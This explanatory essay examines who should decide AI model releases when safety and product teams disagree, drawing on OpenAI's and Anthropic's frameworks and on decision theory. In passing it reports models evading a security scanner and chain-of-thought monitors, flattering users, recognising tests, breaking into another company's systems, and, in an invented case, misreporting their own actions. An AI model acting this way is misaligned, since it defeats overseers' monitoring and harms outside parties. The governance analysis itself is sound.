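# How AI Companies Should Settle Disputes Between Safety and Product Teams

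## What safety and product teams disagree about before a release

In a release decision, an AI company chooses whether to release a new model, release it with limits, delay it or cancel it. Most of these models are large language models, programs that write text and computer code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Two groups of employees prepare the decision. Safety staff find and reduce the model's dangers, and product staff get it to users. They can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model is safe enough, and somebody then has to settle the dispute.

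Such disagreements at OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the press. In November 2026, Axios used more than 20 interviews to describe a split between researchers and executives over the pace of development, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's article *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Two months earlier, OpenAI had cancelled a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026).

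### From training to launch

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company does next for ChatGPT. Staff train the base model further on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many prompts, reward signals score each answer, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

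A model can be released with a fault that nobody chose. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. The company's early explanation was that several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had each looked good alone but combined badly.

Next, the company tests the candidate model. Capability tests measure what it can do, including dangerous things such as finding an unknown security flaw and writing a working attack. Behaviour tests measure what it tends to do, such as whether it stays within its task and reports honestly. OpenAI's list in 2025 began with automated question sets and hands-on sessions with experienced staff, which employees call "vibe checks". It then ran safety tests that could block a launch, which for the most advanced models included red-teaming, in which people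 attack a model to find its faults. The last step was a trial with a small number of real users. The blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users, while tests for deception served more to track progress than to stop a launch. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to treating deception and similar faults as grounds for blocking a launch.

If the tests show dangerous capabilities, the company adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (programs that flag suspicious exchanges), monitor the model's work and halt it, or restrict who gets access. OpenAI did all of this for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol,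 according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The other safeguards are there partly to handle the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse.

Employees often work with a model before the public can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal use as a separate stage between research and external deployment. Internal use can require the same decision as a public launch. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model in internal use that had got around a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. After incidents like this one, the company paused the model's internal use. By September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), new models had to pass an alignment test before staff could use them. The test checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before internal deployment.

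Finally, safety and product teams disagree about the launch date. How much harm a mistake does depends on whether the company can withdraw the model. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update over a Thursday and Friday, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It could not have done this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the files and keep them. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch of an open-weight model due the following week to allow more safety testing, and gave no new date. His colleague Aidan Clark wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

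### What each group does and gets credit for

Safety staff write and run tests, attack the model, build safeguards and advise on whether they are good enough. Product staff work out what customers need from the model, run user trials and prepare the launch. In practice the two roles overlap, and a dispute over safety can start outside the safety department. For example, the testers who had misgivings about the GPT-4o update were experienced model designers.

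There is little public evidence on how companies pay and promote safety and product staff, but it is easier to see what each group can present as a success. Product staff can show a launch on time, growing use, and users who prefer the new version. Safety staff can mostly point to accidents that did not happen, and they can rarely prove that an accident would have happened without their work.

The GPT-4o launch illustrates this. The automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the model, but some of the expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. This is one case, reported by the company that made the mistake, so it doesn't show how often companies put good data ahead of experts' unease. It's easy to see why they might, though, because ten days of favourable user data are easier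 to defend in a meeting than an expert's feeling that something is off.

### Why competent people disagree

Safety and product teams can disagree about a release without either being careless or greedy, partly because test results leave room for interpretation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one of the more realistic methods. Researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's reply, have the new model write another, and count how often it misbehaves. They then compare this forecast with what happens after release. Across forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The method could not assess failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

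A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled almost 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of the simulated traffic. The simulation therefore helps a good deal, but many other tests remain recognisable. A safety researcher can accept a clean result on one of those tests and still doubt that it will hold in real use. A product manager can fairly reply that no finite set of tests would remove this doubt.

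Sometimes accurate evidence supports both launching a model and waiting. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. It also found that Astra had more control over its written chain of thought, the working notes that monitors read for signs of trouble, and could sometimes evade those monitors when researchers told it to. People who want to launch will stress the first finding, while those who want to wait will stress the second.

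Teams can also disagree about how safe a model must be before release. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and reasonable people can differ over what counts as sufficient. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models places them below the company's higher threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, a judgement that Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". The same document raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and Anthropic released the models. Companies can also differ with each other. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough for it to continue. Both may have been right, because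 they were judging different models with different protections.

Some outsiders find the debate odd. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail. The comparison works when the fault is clear and the standard is settled, but neither is true before many AI releases. Baronchelli himself added that the public information did not show how likely the cancelled model was to cause harm.

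Harm and delay also affect different people. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. That company had no say in how OpenAI ran its models. But OpenAI's new safety controls raised its computing overhead during development by 20% and meant longer waits for customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Strict safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems against attack. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had set its safeguards conservatively to release "both safely and quickly", and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, though how much that matters depends on whose sessions they were.

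### Disputes of fact, standard and authority

Some disputes are about facts, such as how often a model misbehaves, how badly, or whether a safeguard works. More evidence can narrow these disputes, though perhaps not before the launch date. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour, and the company accepts that each method has limits. Outside groups can also provide evidence. METR and Apollo Research are among those assessing models and safeguards in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

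In a dispute over standards, the teams disagree about how much misbehaviour is too much. Two people may agree that a model will mislead its user once in a thousand tasks and still disagree about whether to release it. More testing won't resolve that disagreement. A company can set a limit in advance, but someone still has to choose it.

A dispute of authority is about who may decide. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more tests or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. An adviser who loses the argument there can criticize the leaders' decision but can't dispute their authority to make it.

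People tend to mix up disagreements about the measurement with disagreements about the standard. A manager who finds the standard too strict may attack the measurement, because "the test is noisy" is easier to say than "this many failures is fine". One way to separate the two is to ask what each side would do if it knew the true failure rate. If they would still disagree, the dispute is about the standard.

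### Outcomes and terms

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update as planned, despite its testers' doubts. Anthropic released its September 2026 model with limits. The general public got Fable 5.1, which has safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users could get the same model with looser safeguards under the name Mythos 5.1. A company can also delay a model and then release it with limits, whereas cancellation ends the plan for that model. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and released it in September with restricted access to its most advanced cybersecurity functions. Limits seem the natural compromise, though the two teams still have to agree on how strict to make them.

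A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given choice. A veto is the power to stop a release, not just to advise against it. An override is a decision by someone with higher authority to go ahead despite an objection or a veto. Escalation means passing an unresolved disagreement to a more senior person or body under a set rule. An engineer who emails the chief executive outside such a rule has not escalated in this sense.

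The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In August 2026, OpenAI described a working example that puts this burden on those who want to continue. When its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert about an AI agent, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under the opposite rule, the agent would continue until someone proved the alert true. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies similar thinking to training and calls for structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run continues.

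Recorded dissent is a written objection that the company keeps with the decision it opposed, together with the answer it received.

### An invented case

Suppose a company plans to launch a new model in ten days. In 2% of test runs, the model misreports its own actions, for example by claiming it checked a file it never opened. The previous model did this in 0.5% of runs. Product staff say monitoring will catch the failures, but safety staff say nobody has shown that it will.

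### Four answers to "who decides?"

1. The chief executive or other top managers decide after taking advice, an arrangement found in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which leadership can approve or reject what the safety advisers recommend.
2. Safety staff hold a veto, and no release goes ahead without their consent.
3. A board or an outside body decides, or can at least hold up a release, a power that OpenAI (2025) attributed to its board's Safety and Security Committee.
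4. A rule written beforehand decides, by fixing which test results require which protections or rule out a release.

A company can adopt more than one of these arrangements. OpenAI has advisers who recommend, leaders who decide, a board committee that can delay a release, and written capability thresholds. This leaves open which takes precedence when they conflict.

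## What theory says about vetoes, advice and the burden of proof

Each of the four answers has theoretical support, mostly from economists who study how organisations make decisions. Comparing the answers requires a standard for a good decision, usually expected loss.

### The expected-loss rule

Under this rule, a company releases a model only if the probability of harm times the size of the harm is below the loss from waiting. If a bad release would cause a loss of 100 and waiting would cause a loss of 5, the company should release when the probability of harm is below 5%. Only the ratio between the two losses affects the decision, so the units don't matter. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) applies the same rule to ordinary product changes, where a company launches a change if the expected loss from launching is lower than from rolling back. Stakeholders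 define the losses, so people at the company can still disagree about how bad each outcome would be.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a version of the rule to work out how much testing a release needs. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, the company should release only if the odds are at least 100 to 1 that the model is acceptable. Suppose the odds start out even, and an unsafe model does harm on 1 prompt in 100 while an acceptable one does harm on 1 in 200. The company then needs 915 test results with no failures to justify release. If the unsafe model does harm on only 1 prompt in 10,000, and the acceptable one still does so half as often, the company needs 92,097.

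For rare harms, then, clean test results may barely change anyone's mind, and the decision depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. In the invented case of the model that misreports its own actions, the same evidence would delay the launch if product staff had to show that monitoring will catch the failures, but allow it if safety staff had to show that it won't. Engineers faced this kind of reversal in the burden of proof before the Challenger space shuttle launch in 1986.

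The expected-loss rule also determines which side should bear the burden of proof. If a bad release would cause 20 times as much loss as a needless delay, the odds that the release is safe must be at least 20 to 1 to justify it. When the odds before testing are only 9 to 1, the people who want to release have to bring more evidence. If a bad release would cause only twice as much loss, odds of 9 to 1 are already enough, and the objectors have to bring the evidence.

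### The case for a veto

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared centralised and decentralised ways of approving projects, in which people's mistakes combine differently. To apply their approach to a release, suppose that 10% of candidate models are unsafe, and that each reviewer passes an unsafe model 20% of the time and blocks a safe one 10% of the time. The reviewers' mistakes are independent, and a needless block counts as a loss of 5.

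| Who must approve | Unsafe models released | Safe models blocked | Expected loss if a bad release costs 100 | Expected loss if a bad release costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% | 2.45 | 0.65 |
| Both of two reviewers | 4% | 19% | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| Either of two reviewers | 36% | 1% | 3.65 | 0.41 |

If a bad release causes a loss of 100 and there is one reviewer, the loss from bad releases is 10% × 20% × 100, or 2. The loss from needless blocks is 90% × 10% × 5, or 0.45. Requiring both reviewers to approve gives each a veto and roughly halves the total loss. When a bad release causes a loss of only 10, the ranking reverses, and the company does best if either reviewer can approve a release alone.

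The veto does better than a single reviewer once the loss from a bad release exceeds about 25. The rules "both must approve" and "either may approve" give different results only when the two reviewers disagree. With these numbers, a model that splits the reviewers is safe with odds of about 5 to 1, so blocking it makes sense if the loss from a bad release is more than five times the loss from a needless block. A veto therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model when reviewers disagree, and it suits decisions where a bad release is much worse than a delay.

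Reviews also take time and money. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz weighed the gains from more evaluation against its cost to work out how many reviewers an organisation should have and how much agreement it should require. If the second review in this example cost 0.2 per model, a veto would be worth having only if a bad release caused a loss of more than about 38. A single reviewer would be best for losses between about 13 and 38, and letting either of two reviewers approve would be best for smaller losses.

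### When the second reviewer adds little

The argument depends heavily on the reviewers making different mistakes. If both rely on the same flawed test and follow its result, they always agree. Requiring both approvals then gives error rates of 20% and 10%, the same as one reviewer, and the expected loss returns to 2.45. If the reviewers miss the same unsafe models but raise false alarms about different safe ones, the loss rises to 2.86, so the company would be better off without the veto.

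Even partial overlap in what reviewers miss makes additional reviewers much less useful. Suppose that 10% of unsafe models have a fault that no reviewer's test can find, and each reviewer still misses 20% of unsafe models overall. Two reviewers would then let through about 11% of unsafe models, instead of the 4% expected if their misses were independent, and adding more reviewers could never bring this below 10%. Sah (1991) discusses an engineering theorem under which enough unreliable components can make a completely reliable system, but points out that this requires an infinite number of components, which for an economist means an infinite cost.

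An AI model can be the source of the shared mistake. If it detects that it is being tested and follows one strategy for looking safe, every test result depends on that strategy. Kaur shows that this limits the total evidence from any combination of such tests. Similar prompts cause a milder version of the problem. If a benchmark has 520 prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, it provides only about as much evidence as 150 independent prompts. A safety team with a veto should therefore have some evidence of its own, preferably from a different method.

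Reviewers may also become less careful when they know that someone else is checking. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) models a boss and an adviser who each have some evidence about a project, where the adviser leans towards accepting it. If both must vote yes, the adviser can be less cautious, because a yes only takes effect when the boss agrees. In the release example, if each reviewer relaxed enough to pass 45% of unsafe models, the two together would let through as many unsafe models as one careful reviewer would. The paper finds that the boss does better to ask for advice and then decide alone.

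### The case for managers who take advice

A manager who hears both reviewers can choose the right rule for each model, blocking on a split verdict when a bad release would be disastrous and approving when the harm would be small. In the example, she gets the 1.26 in the first situation and the 0.41 in the second, and neither fixed rule achieves both. This is a strong argument for letting top managers decide, provided the advice they get is honest and detailed.

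Advisers who have a stake in a decision often won't report everything they know. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who has information a decision-maker needs but wants a somewhat different outcome. The expert reports only a broad category. Suppose that a model's risk is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The manager wants precautions that match the risk, while the safety adviser always wants them 0.1 higher. If the adviser reported exact numbers and the manager believed them, the adviser would add 0.1 each time. The manager would learn to subtract it, and the adviser would exaggerate more.

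If losses grow with the square of the error, the adviser can credibly report only that the risk is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). The manager responds with precautions of 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees a risk of exactly 0.3 wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so gains nothing by using the wrong word. But "high" now covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so the manager can't tell a moderate problem from a terrible one. If the adviser wants precautions at least 0.25 higher than the manager does, no report is credible. The same applies to product staff who always want fewer precautions than the manager does.

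Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded that a manager should often let the expert decide rather than rely on the expert's advice. In the example, if the safety adviser decides, precautions are always 0.1 too high for the manager. The average squared error is 0.01, compared with about 0.03 when the manager relies on vague advice. Delegation works as long as the disagreement is small relative to the manager's own uncertainty. Dessein also found that a manager who delegates usually does worse by keeping a veto over the expert's choice, unless their interests are extremely far apart. Because the manager holds that veto, it resembles an executive's override more than a safety team's power to block, so the result is an argument against casual overrides.

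Later work shows how much this depends on the assumptions. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, found that a boss who doesn't know which way the expert leans may prefer to take advice and keep control. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, the expert chooses what to investigate. An expert who has the final decision studies whatever serves their own aims, but one who has to persuade somebody may look for information that is useful to both. In those cases, advice works better than delegation. Safety staff choose many of their own tests, so this objection to giving them the decision seems relevant.

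Dessein's argument suits graded decisions, such as how strict the limits on a release should be. For yes-or-no decisions, Garfagnini and colleagues found that delegation has no advantage over advice if the adviser's bias is small and the boss has no evidence of her own, since she will follow the recommendation anyway. If she does have evidence, advice is better. But all these models assume that the boss has time to listen and understands what she hears.

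### Who really decides

A chief executive can have the right to make a decision but little control over it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control real authority. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out what a set of projects is worth, and either may fail. If the boss succeeds, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate succeeds, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because she would probably choose something worse on her own.

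Suppose she has formal authority in every case, but finds out 20% of the time while he finds out 80% of the time. She then makes the real choice in 20% of cases and he makes it in 64%. In the remaining 16%, neither knows enough to go ahead.

Urgency shifts real authority further towards the subordinate, because a boss with little time checks a proposal less carefully and is more likely to approve it. A product team that brings a model to the chief executive ten days before launch may have more real authority than one that brings it three months before. Aghion and Tirole also suggest, without working it out formally, that a subordinate might gain by proposing a project late if the boss would dislike it. If so, a late request for approval deserves more scrutiny, although a tight deadline leaves less time for it.

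Their model also supports giving safety staff some decision rights, because people investigate more when the boss can't overrule them. Suppose the boss is informed half the time, and her favourite choice is worth 60% as much to the subordinate as his own. If she can overrule him, finding out the facts gains him, on average, 50% of what his favourite choice is worth to him. If she can't, it gains him 70%. When their aims differ a lot, he is also more willing to share what he already knows, because she can't use it to overrule him. However, the boss loses control when she delegates, so Aghion and Tirole expect bosses to keep decisions that matter a great deal to them, which at an AI company would include the release of its main model.

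A company can also choose something in between. Under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the subordinate acts without prior approval, and the boss can reverse the decision only with difficulty, so she steps in only when a lot is at stake. For a release, this could be a safety veto that the chief executive can override only by giving the board written reasons. If she can override it easily, the safety team is in effect only giving advice.

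Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, doubt that a company can formally give away decision rights, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. In their view, formal authority exists only at the top. By this argument, a safety veto inside a company lasts only as long as the boss would lose more by taking it back than by respecting it, for example because staff would resign or customers would stop trusting the company.

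Someone also has to decide what happens after a veto. Mylovanov (2004) studied arrangements in which one person proposes and another can only accept or reject, with a default outcome after a rejection. He showed that such an arrangement can do as well as any other workable arrangement without payments if the default is well chosen. In a release dispute, the default could be cancellation, a two-week delay for specific tests, or a release with tighter limits. Product staff will prepare a more cautious proposal if they expect to dislike the default. But a default of cancellation could make safety staff reluctant to use the veto over a moderate concern.

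### The selection objection

Giving the head of safety a veto over releases may change who gets the job, because executives then have more reason to appoint someone who will rarely use it. So the right comparison may be between a perceptive adviser without a veto and a less perceptive person with one.

The release example shows how this could cancel the benefit. Suppose the first reviewer still misses 20% of unsafe models and the company appoints a veto-holder who misses 60%. Together they let through 12%. If the company instead has an adviser who misses only 20%, but the boss follows the adviser's objections only half the time, the result is again 12%. If the veto-holder and the adviser are equally prone to false alarms, the adviser also causes fewer needless blocks, so a weak veto-holder can be worse than a good adviser whom the boss often ignores.

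In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz also found that the quality of managers varies more over time when appointments are centralised, partly because one very capable person can do a lot of good in a centralised system. A company where one person chooses the head of safety could therefore do very well or very badly.

The reply to this objection is that the people whose releases the veto could stop should not choose who holds it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person who can stop a release should not report to the chief executive, and that the company should not be able to dismiss them. An independent body would pay them from a fund that several AI companies pay into. The paper's test of independence is "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". This answers much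 of the objection, but whoever makes the appointment can still choose badly. The objection also applies to advisers, since an executive who dislikes bad news can appoint an agreeable adviser too, although a veto gives the executive a stronger reason to do so.

### The case for a board or an outside body

So far, the example has assumed that the decision-maker bears all the losses. Suppose instead that a bad release does 100 units of damage, but only 10 fall on the company. A manager who counts only the company's losses will let either reviewer approve a release alone. The company's expected loss is then 0.41, but the total expected loss to everyone is 3.65. Requiring both approvals would reduce that total to 1.26. Better tests and more honest advice won't solve this problem, because the manager is applying the rule correctly but leaving out the losses that fall on others.

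The best theoretical reason for giving outsiders power over releases is that they can take into account harm to people outside the company. A board may help if its members take a longer view than the executives, but it still looks after the company's interests. Rosenbacke and colleagues base their proposal on bank supervision, where supervisors can ask questions, then issue warnings and finally give orders. A warning has little force if the bank knows that an order will never follow. Their proposal would let AI supervisors stop a short list of actions, including the release of models above a stated capability level.

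But distance from the company has drawbacks. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to approve what they are given. Outsiders may know even less, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that supervisors can depend on the companies they supervise for information and expertise. Supervisors may also hesitate to use their strongest powers. The Swiss financial regulator FINMA was concerned about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023, and used many of its powers but not its strongest one.

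An outside body can also be too cautious. If it takes the blame for every bad release but loses nothing from a needless delay, it will block too many releases. Its members need some reason to care about what users lose when a release is delayed.

### The case for rules fixed beforehand

People can agree on a standard more easily before they know which model will fail it. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, the company must have protections Y in place". Later that year, Karnofsky (2024) specified that the company would delay deployment if needed. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model, and does so before anyone has a launch date to defend.

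Garfagnini and colleagues showed that a boss can also gain by committing in advance to how she will respond to advice, even if she must later ignore some of her own evidence. An adviser who knows how she will respond may apply a higher standard before recommending approval.

Without a written rule, standards can drift. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that somebody in 2020 might have chosen to pause AI development at signs of deception or a breakout from containment in a toy example. It argues that models have since done these things and that developers should act as if they had made the commitments. A sceptic could reply that people have also learned since 2020 which of these signs are dangerous. Both could be right, so it helps to write down the reason for a threshold along with the threshold.

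The weakness of advance rules is that they rely on guesses about future models. A company might require two approvals because it expects a bad release to do 100 units of damage. If the next model could do only 10, the rule produces an expected loss of 0.90 instead of 0.41. A rule can also miss a danger nobody foresaw. And people still have to decide whether a model has met the rule's conditions. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that rules don't eliminate discretion but "relocate it" into defining, measuring and verifying those conditions.

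Competition makes it harder to keep a strict rule. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next week, waiting prevents less harm and hurts the company more. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped several commitments in February 2026. The argument is valid if the rival will release its model whether or not the company waits. But every company can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all act on it, none of them waits.

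Being able to revise a rule protects a company from its own bad guesses but also weakens the commitment. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) defended Anthropic's changes and noted that the company had always been able to revise its policy. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. A compromise would be to let the company change its rules for future models but not for one already awaiting a decision.

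### The missing numbers

Nobody knows the real error rates or costs, and theory can't supply them. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, treats the cost of delay as "not directly observable" and says it varies between companies and releases. It therefore tries a range of values and uses one at which the decision is not trivial. This is a reasonable way to study how a model behaves, but a company can't use it to find out what a month's delay would cost.

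Error rates are hard to learn even with good records. The harm from releasing an unsafe model may show up later, but nobody finds out what would have happened if a blocked model had been released.

The conclusions are sensitive to these unknowns. If 2% of candidate models are unsafe instead of 10%, the veto beats a single reviewer only when the loss from a bad release exceeds about 138, compared with 25 before. If that loss is 100, the best rule is to let either reviewer approve, which has an expected loss of 0.77, compared with 1.01 if both must approve. Two people could therefore accept the whole calculation and still disagree about the veto because one thinks 10% of models are unsafe and the other thinks 2% are.

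## What AI companies' written policies say about who decides

AI companies have had to choose who decides without knowing those numbers. Their safety frameworks mostly let top managers make the final decision after taking advice from safety staff. The frameworks differ more on what the board learns, who picks the advisers and what happens when managers reject the advice. OpenAI has published three versions of its policy on who decides since 2023.

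### OpenAI's 2023 draft

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) divided the work between four groups. A Preparedness team tested models, forecast risks and sent a monthly report to the other three. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members came from across the company, judged each case the team submitted. Its chair then sent the case, with proposed next steps and reasons, to OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designated) and copied the board and the Preparedness team. Leadership made the final decision, but the board could reverse it or order a different course.

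The advisers had no veto. Leadership could decide without them, because the group did not "have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group therefore could not block a release by leaving its review unfinished.

The draft also contained a written rule. OpenAI scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards, and promised to release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. It could not continue developing a model that still scored critical. The draft therefore combined two of the four answers to "who decides?", a rule written beforehand and a decision by top managers. The managers had more power than the rule, though, because they made the final decision on changes to the scores and the framework through the same process.

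OpenAI illustrated the process with two invented cases. In one, the Preparedness team finds that a newly trained model has reached high risk for persuasion. In the other, it forecasts that a model will reach critical cybersecurity risk within six months. In both cases, the advisers accept the evidence, leadership agrees with them, and the board overrules no one. Neither example covers a chief executive who rejects the advice, which is when people would most need to consult the document.

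One provision, which came close to recorded dissent, required anyone proposing a change to the framework to summarise the evidence for and against it. OpenAI did not extend this requirement to releases.

### The 2025 framework

OpenAI replaced the draft in April 2025 and still based its release decisions on the new version in 2026. Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads it and decides whether the model has crossed the "High" or "Critical" threshold in any of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI that speeds up AI research. If so, the group also reads a Safeguards Report, which covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well each protection works and how much risk remains.

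OpenAI sets indicative test scores in advance, but the group then makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold, taking into account how far it trusts the tests. It can also ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.

| | 2023 draft | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | The Preparedness team | Staff, with no team named in the decision-making rules |
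| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board | The board |
| How the board finds out | Monthly reports, and documents sent without its having to ask | A board committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports |
| Who appoints the advisers | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
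| Condition for release | Remaining risk of medium or below | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the tests | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |

Under the 2025 text, the board can reverse a decision, including by stopping a release that the chief executive has approved. This power is easy to miss because it appears in an appendix on decision-making, while the introduction mentions only that the board's Safety and Security Committee "provides oversight".

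OpenAI's board may now be less likely to know when to step in. Under the draft, the board received each case along with the advisers' reasoning. Under the 2025 rules, nobody has to tell the board or its committee that leadership has rejected a recommendation. OpenAI may in practice send the committee everything, and the committee can ask for any report it needs, but directors have little reason to ask about a disagreement they haven't heard of.

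The change in the release condition also left more to judgement. Under the draft, people could argue about whether a model's remaining risk was medium or high, but a high score ruled out release. Now they argue about whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI made the change because it found that the low and medium levels played no part in its work, and that rerunning capability tests on a protected model was a poor way to measure the protections. Assessing each safeguard separately probably gives better evidence, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has kept its promise.

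### What the advisers control

The Safety Advisory Group has some decision rights. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It has the final say on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. It can also choose when to demand deeper tests of a model that seems close to a Critical threshold. These rights give the group some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because leadership will often have to rely on evidence that the group requested.

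The burden of proof also favours caution during the group's deliberations, because the group recommends release only when it is confident that the safeguards are good enough. The case then goes to leadership, which can accept "any residual risks". Leadership is supposed to keep the same commitment to sufficient safeguards, but it judges its own compliance.

OpenAI asks the group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. This is sensible advice for choosing between two equally good protections. But the advisers could soften their recommendations to avoid a delay, and the chief executive, not knowing this, could then discount them again for the same delay. Under the expected-loss rule, the loss from waiting should count only once.

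Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, a role that OpenAI expects to rotate. One-year terms bring in new people, but they also let leadership drop an adviser who objects too often without having to dismiss them. The objection that executives will choose agreeable safety staff therefore applies here, even though the group has no veto.

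### When people at OpenAI disagree

If the advisers disagree, the chair makes the final decision for the group, which prevents a divided group from holding up a release indefinitely. The rules do not require the chair to pass on the minority's view, so a chief executive could receive the same recommendation from an almost evenly split group as from a unanimous one.

If the advisory group and leadership disagree, leadership decides. OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. It does not promise to document why leadership rejected a recommendation or to send the group an answer. The company promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it could do so without mentioning that anyone had advised against the release.

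Other OpenAI employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. They can also raise concerns about violations of the framework or how the company is carrying it out, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports of non-compliance. It is less clear what an employee can do if leaders followed every step but the employee thinks they misjudged the risk.

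The framework sets no time limit for any of these stages. It includes a fast track for urgent risks but doesn't define "urgently" in days. If a product team submits its reports a week before launch, the advisers aren't guaranteed a minimum time to read them, and leadership has no deadline for responding.

### Disputes outside the framework

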